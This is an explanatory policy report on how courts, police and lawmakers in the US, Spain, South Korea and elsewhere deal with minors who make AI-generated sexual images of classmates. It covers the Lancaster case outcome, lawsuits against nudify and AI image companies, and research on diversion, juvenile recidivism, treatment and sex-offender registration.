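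Legislators could fix this by applying the same juvenile offence to real and fake pictures, exempting only images that everyone shown had agreed to. They could still reserve heavier charges for threats, sales or repeated abuse. A minor who shares a picture of themselves should not face a charge under either rule.

### What the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends

The Committee is a group of independent experts who monitor the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Its general comments interpret the treaty but do not bind courts directly, and the United States has never ratified the Convention.

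General Comment No. 24 (2019), on child justice, encourages countries to set the age of criminal responsibility at 14 or higher. Spain and South Korea meet this standard, but Victoria, England and Wales do not. It also calls for detention to be used only as a last resort and for the shortest suitable time. It opposes listing children on public offender registers, and advises against non-public registers that make it harder for them to return to ordinary life. Spain's register may conflict with that advice if a deepfake made at 14 later keeps someone from working with children.

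In General Comment No. 25 (2021), on the digital environment, the Committee says countries should not criminalise children for sexual images they make of themselves and share with consent and only for private use. This would protect the girl in the Maryland case if her friends had agreed to receive the video and keep it private, but not a boy who made a fake of someone else. For children accused of breaking cybercrime laws more generally, the Committee recommends prevention and alternatives to criminal justice wherever possible.

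The Committee accepts diversion only when there is compelling evidence that the child committed the offence, and the child freely admits responsibility and agrees to take part. A court may therefore still need to decide what happened if a boy denies making the picture or admits only to a milder version.

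## Court and police records: what happens to minors who are caught

Courts usually hear cases against minors in private, so very few outcomes are public. The fullest record comes from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where more than 100 students and parents watched a judge decide what should happen to two boys who made sexual deepfakes of their classmates.

### Lancaster, Pennsylvania

The boys were 14 and attended Lancaster Country Day School, a private school. They shared their pictures with each other on Discord, a messaging platform. In November 2023 one of them, apparently by mistake, sent a picture to a chat room that included other students. Someone reported it to Safe2Say, the state's anonymous tip line for school safety, which alerted the school.

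The school did not contact the police, and the boys went on making pictures until May 2024, according to The Inquirer's *Lancaster County teens who created AI nude images of classmates*. That month, parents went to the police themselves. One mother had found her daughter crying about naked pictures of herself when she picked her up from school. At first, the mother heard of about ten other girls in such pictures.

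The Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) reports that police recovered 347 images and videos and identified 60 people in them, 48 of whom were students at the school. All but one of the 60 were minors, which matches the 59 counts of sexual abuse that each boy faced. The district attorney announced the charges in December 2024, 13 months after the tip.

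On 12 March 2026 the boys, by then 16, admitted 59 felony counts of making CSAM, as well as conspiracy and a misdemeanour, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teenagers Admit in Juvenile Court to Numerous Felonies* (2026). The judge adjudicated both delinquent. On 25 March he ordered each boy to serve six months of probation, do 60 hours of community service and pay $12,000 towards the victims' counselling, according to the office's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. They may not contact the victims.

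If each boy pays $12,000 and 59 girls share the money equally, each girl gets about $400, enough for a few counselling sessions.

*Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the hearing. Girls spoke of having anxiety attacks and having to identify for detectives their own faces in pornographic pictures. One said she had needed trauma therapy just to walk around her neighbourhood. Another accused one of the boys of "fake empathy", because girls had confided in him about the pictures before they knew he had helped make them.

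The judge said adults would probably have gone to state prison for the same acts. He also said he had not heard either boy apologise or take responsibility, and both declined several chances to speak. If they stay out of further legal trouble, the case can come off their records after two years.

One of the defence lawyers said the charges raised "very interesting, underlying legal issues" that courts would have to settle in a different case, but she did not name them. Timing may be one. Pennsylvania's law defining AI-made sexual images of minors as CSAM dates from late 2024, after the boys had stopped, and a new criminal law generally can't apply to earlier acts. Because of the boys' admissions, no court had to decide whether the older law covered their pictures.

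The response was fairly light, which is odd given how serious the findings were. The published conditions don't include any treatment or education for the boys, although a probation officer may have arranged some privately. The judge's decision came 28 months after the tip, long after it could have stopped the boys. Most of that time passed after the police became involved, so the school was not responsible for all of the delay.

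### Almendralejo, Spain

A Spanish court dealt with a larger group more quickly. The Almendralejo pictures came to light in September 2023, and by July 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz had found 15 minors responsible for 20 offences of creating child abuse images and 20 offences against the victims' moral integrity. It gave each minor a year of supervised probation and ordered them to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology.

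The Spanish court imposed probation twice as long as the Lancaster judge did and explicitly included education. Neither court detained anyone. Any boys under 14 who took part in the Spanish case were too young to prosecute.

No one has published a follow-up of the 15, so it is unknown whether the classes changed their behavior. The court decided quickly enough that a girl who was 13 when the pictures spread would probably have learned the result while she was still at the same school and still seeing these boys.

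### South Korea's police figures

South Korea is unusual because its National Police Agency publishes the ages of people it identifies as suspects in sexual deepfake cases.

| Period | Suspects | Teenagers | Aged 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | 682 | 548 (80%) | 104 |
| 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 963 | 669 (69%) | 72 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | About 1,450 | 895 (62%) | Not given here |

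The periods overlap, so adding the rows would count many suspects twice. "Teenagers" here means everyone aged 10 to 19, so some were legally adults. The figures also include deepfakes of adults, and of teachers and celebrities as well as classmates.

Police caught more teenagers in sexual deepfake cases, but teenagers' share of those caught fell because the number of adults rose faster. A special police crackdown and new laws against keeping or viewing such pictures may explain the rise in adults. School cases are easier to solve than those on anonymous channels, since classmates often know who made the picture. Early figures may therefore have overstated the share of makers who were teenagers.

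Police detained 59 of the 963 suspects in the second period, or about 6%, but that figure includes adults. The 72 youngest suspects were below the age of criminal responsibility, so only a family court could deal with them. The police figures don't show how many older teenagers also went to family court, how many faced a criminal trial, or what happened to them afterwards.

Korean schools have their own process, separate from the courts, so a student can be disciplined without a court hearing. A school violence committee can order anything from a written apology to a transfer to another school, and it can expel students who are past the age of compulsory education.

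The United States has more than six times South Korea's population, but the press has reported only a small number of charges against minors there. The number of American teenagers who make these pictures is probably much higher. South Korea's police searched for cases and published a national count, while American cases are spread across thousands of local police forces and nobody compiles a total.

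### American charges in 2026

In Union County, North Carolina, two boys face charges of second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor over the pictures made from a softball photo. The school's police officer filed the charges, according to Focal News, and the girls' mothers said prosecutors had taken the case to juvenile court, with a hearing due in late November. The officer told the mothers that one boy had deleted the picture from his phone. Deleting it may count in his favour, but it can't remove copies that other students kept. No outcome was public by early December.

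Other cases moved quickly. *Two Putnam County Juveniles Charged in AI Image Investigation* (Chase, 2026) reported that the sheriff in Putnam County, Tennessee, learned on 31 August of sexual images circulating at a high school, and that two juveniles had been taken to a detention centre by the following evening. They allegedly shared real sexual pictures from one boy's phone along with AI-made ones. The Kentucky middle school student charged in September also went to juvenile detention, according to Adams. *Parents* (Littlehales, 2026) reported in July that a teenager near Raleigh, North Carolina, faces several sexual exploitation charges over altered pictures of girls.

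Similar conduct can lead to very different charges:

| Case | Charge | Outcome known to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Westfield, New Jersey | None | No criminal case |
| Radnor, Pennsylvania | Harassment | None |
| Council Rock, Pennsylvania | Unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor | None |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, plus others | Probation, service and restitution |
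| Union County, North Carolina | Second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor | None yet |

New Jersey 101.5 reported that no charges were filed at Westfield. The three Pennsylvania cases ended differently even though they happened in the same state within about two and a half years. The evidence explains some of the difference, since police had hundreds of pictures at Lancaster and none at Radnor. But the charge also depends on what a local prosecutor thinks of teenagers who do this, and a family has no way to check whether a similar case in the next county ended differently.

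Detention before a hearing is not a sentence, and the two reports of it don't give its length. A judge may have ordered it to protect witnesses or prevent more sharing. Even so, a few days in detention could be harsher for a 13-year-old than anything the Lancaster judge ordered.

### Why sealed files make every tally partial

Pennsylvania opened the Lancaster hearings to the public because the boys were admitting to charges that would be felonies for adults. Officials have refused to discuss the Radnor and Council Rock cases, citing the confidentiality of juvenile proceedings. The public therefore learns most about the cases with the most serious charges.

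Cases also become hard to trace at earlier stages. An officer may speak to the boy's parents without writing anything that mentions AI. If prosecutors choose diversion, there may be no court file. Public records may also not stay public. The Lancaster case could disappear from the boys' records in 2028, which is good for them but means that a researcher who searches later would not find it.

Official statistics usually sort cases by offence, so they may not show which ones involved AI. A boy who made a fake nude and a boy who forwarded a real one may both appear under the same CSAM law. Riana Pfefferkorn's Stanford HAI brief reports that criminal charges against students appear to be rare in the United States. She searched news reports and legal trackers, which are probably the best sources available, but they would miss a sealed case that no journalist heard about.

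Courts could publish totals without making any child's file public. A state could report each year how many juvenile cases involved AI-made sexual images, the ages of the minors accused, how many cases ended in diversion and how many of the minors returned to court within two years. It should combine figures from small counties so that neighbours can't identify the children.

### Suits by the Lancaster families

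Parents in Lancaster first sued the school in November 2024, and its head and board president resigned the next day. In June 2026, families filed a larger federal suit against the school and several AI companies that they could not name (Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*). The plaintiffs, 13 of the girls and 18 parents, are also suing the two boys and the boys' parents.

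The central dispute is over how the school responded to the tip in November 2023, and the families' allegations have not been proved. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint, the families say the school did little more than interview the accused student, who denied the accusation. They say it checked no devices, questioned no other students and did not warn parents. They also allege that it later withheld information from the police, and that an administrator told parents "boys will be boys".

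The school asked the court in July to dismiss the suit. It argues that the tip had already gone to law enforcement, because the Attorney General's office runs Safe2Say and could have alerted the local police, WHP 580 reports. The school also says it investigated and sent its findings to that office in December 2023. Neither point contradicts the families' claim that nobody at the school called the police.

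The district attorney decided in 2024 that the school committed no crime, because Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse excluded harm by one child to another. That decision does not settle the civil case, because a school can comply with a reporting law and still be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care of students it knows may be in danger.

The families also rely on Title IX. For harassment between students, the Supreme Court requires proof that a school knew about severe harassment and was "deliberately indifferent" to it, which is harder to show than carelessness. Title IX also may not cover this private school. The families say it does, because the school took part in a federal programme that subsidises internet access and received a federal pandemic loan.

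A more basic problem with the claim against the AI companies is that the families don't know which companies made the tools. They hope to find out through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. They are suing under a federal law that sets minimum damages of $150,000 for victims of certain child exploitation crimes. If all 13 girls won that amount from one company, it would owe nearly $2 million, far more than the boys have to pay. But the families would have to show that the company committed one of those crimes, most of which require some form of knowledge.

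The families filed a second amended complaint on 23 November 2026. An amended complaint normally replaces the earlier version, so the school will have to answer it or renew its request to dismiss. The court has made no findings on the allegations.

### Suits against ClothOff, xAI and Stability AI

A 17-year-old girl in New Jersey is suing the company behind the nudify app ClothOff in federal court. She says classmates used it three years ago to make fake nudes of her and other girls, then shared them on Snapchat. According to New Jersey 101.5, she also blames the app in her complaint for pictures of 21 girls aged 11 to 17 in Spain in September 2023. She wants the court to take the site off the internet.

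ClothOff has said it is "technically impossible" to make CSAM with its service and that it blocks attempts to use pictures of minors, Indicator reports. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiff's lawyers could test those claims. They could also investigate their allegation that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's software. If that is true, shutting down ClothOff might disrupt several sites. The case was still under way in 2026. Enforcing a judgment may be harder than winning one, because the company is registered in the British Virgin Islands and its alleged developers appear to live in Belarus.

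In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a proposed class action. Their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege that xAI profited from a tool that turned real photos of the girls into CSAM, including by licensing it to other apps. In July they added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which develops the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion.

The reports do not give the age of the person accused in the Tennessee case, so it may not involve a minor harming minors. The two new plaintiffs accuse adults. One says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a photo taken when she was about 11 (Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026)). The case still matters to students because the proposed classes include people across the country whose photos from when they were minors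 were put through these tools, no matter who uploaded them.

In the new complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the app on the Tennessee suspect's phone relied on Stability AI's technology. They also allege that Stability AI strengthened the safeguards in one version of its model, then weakened them in the next after users complained, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. Proving this would help them show that a safer model was possible. Stability AI told NPR that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion it does not make safety a top priority is "categorically wrong". xAI, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond to NPR or CyberScoop.

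The plaintiffs are seeking money and better safeguards. Lieff Cabraser bases the case on the same federal damages law as the Lancaster suit, along with an anti-trafficking law and state law. No ruling on the claims has been reported. A court will probably have to decide whether a model developer is responsible for a picture that someone made through another company's app. That decision would affect many more school cases than a judgment against one nudify site.

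### Accountability or treatment

Many of the girls and parents at the Lancaster hearing wanted the boys to face what they had done, and some called them "sick and twisted". Their argument does not depend on whether the boys are likely to do it again, because a person who has seriously wronged 59 others owes them something. A court can say so publicly and, unlike a counsellor, can order restitution and enforce a ban on contact.

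But accountability is not the same as a severe sentence. Much of what the girls described was disbelief, the boys' silence and the fear that the pictures would resurface. A longer sentence would not have helped with any of these, but a full list of everyone who had received the pictures might have.

Pfefferkorn agrees that the pictures are illegal and a form of sexual abuse, but she is deeply sceptical of criminal punishment for students. She argues that minors understand consequences less well than adults, that their motives range from joking to blackmail, and that the United States already locks up young people at a higher rate than other countries. She wants states to consult educators, psychologists and victims' advocates before they extend criminal penalties to juveniles.

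Her interviews can't show what most victims want. Of the 52 people she and her colleagues interviewed, two had appeared in such pictures as children, one was a victim's parent and one was a victim's lawyer. The others disagreed with one another, and one person involved in writing state laws supported criminal punishment because they saw the crime as "adult" in nature.

Supporters of prosecution also hope to deter other students. Research on deterrence generally finds that the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of the penalty. The Lancaster case fits that finding, since the boys kept making pictures for six months after the tip, when they had good reason to think that nothing much would happen. A search of their phones that November might have protected more girls than any sentence two years later. A heavy penalty also can't deter teenagers who think making these pictures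 is legal, as one in five did in Thorn's survey.

Formal prosecution may do harm in less serious cases. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010) reviewed 29 randomised trials with 7,304 young people, comparing formal court processing with release or diversion. Court processing did not reduce later offending and appeared to increase it slightly. Few of these young people had committed sexual offences, so the review is weak evidence about a boy who targeted dozens of girls, though more relevant to one who made a single picture on a dare.

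Diversion is reasonable for a first picture that reached only a few people, provided the boy admits it and the girl gets protection. Court is more appropriate when a boy targeted many people, made threats or continued after a warning. The number of girls the Lancaster boys targeted would be enough to justify court.

### Whether minors do it again

Few young people whom courts find responsible for a sexual offence are known to commit another, although people often assume that they are likely to become adult sex offenders. Caldwell (2016), in *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates*, combined 106 data sets on 33,783 such young people. Over about five years, 4.9% came to the authorities' attention for another sexual offence. In the studies from 2000 onwards, the rate was 2.75%.

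At the lower rate, about 28 of every 1,000 boys would be caught for another sexual offence. A sentence meant to keep all 1,000 away from other people would therefore be unnecessary for most of them. Other kinds of reoffending are much more common. In an earlier review, Caldwell (2010) found that about 43% committed a new offence of some sort.

These rates are hard to apply to deepfakes. Most of the young people in the studies had committed offences involving physical contact, and nearly all the data predate nudify apps. A boy who makes a fake nude out of curiosity may be less likely than they were to assault anyone, but he may be more likely to make another picture because it takes a few minutes and he can do it alone.

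The studies also count only offences that the authorities discovered. More than a quarter of the young makers in Thorn's first survey said they had shown the picture to no one, so a boy who repeats the offence may never appear in the figures. If the authorities learned of only one repeat offender in five, a recorded reoffending rate of 2.75% would mean a true rate of nearly 14%. The term "first offence" can also be misleading, since the Lancaster boys had no earlier adjudication for deepfakes but had made about 350 pictures before the police stopped them.

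Some good evidence supports treatment. Borduin, Schaeffer and Heiblum (2009) randomly assigned 48 young people who had committed sexual offences either to multisystemic therapy, which works with the family, school and friends, or to the usual local services. Nearly nine years later, police had arrested 8% of the therapy group for another sexual crime, compared with 46% of the group that received the usual services.

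Those results are impressive, but 46% is far above the usual reoffending rate, so these were probably high-risk young people. If only 3% of boys would reoffend without treatment, a therapy that prevented four out of five new offences would spare about 2 boys in 100 from another arrest. Intensive therapy therefore makes most sense for boys with a wider pattern of sexual aggression. For the rest, a shorter programme about consent and the harm they caused is probably enough, though nobody has tested one on boys who made sexual deepfakes.

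### What registration does

Research in South Carolina has not shown that registering minors as sex offenders deters sexual offences. Supporters argue that registration discourages reoffending and warns the public. Letourneau and Armstrong (2008) compared 111 registered boys in the state with 111 similar unregistered boys. Over about four years, the 222 boys had only two new convictions for sexual offences, too few to show any benefit. Later research in the state also found no sign that registration discouraged other boys from committing a first offence.

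Registration may also endanger the boys themselves. Letourneau and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 250 boys in treatment for harmful sexual behaviour. Those who had been on a register were about four times as likely to report a recent suicide attempt, and about five times as likely to say an adult had approached them for sex in the past year. The survey can't prove that registration caused this, because courts may have registered boys who already had more serious problems. But nobody has found a benefit large enough to justify the risk.

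None of these boys had made a sexual deepfake. The case for registering someone who has made one is even weaker, because sex offender registers are meant to warn neighbours that an offender lives nearby, and a boy can use an app to harm a girl from anywhere.
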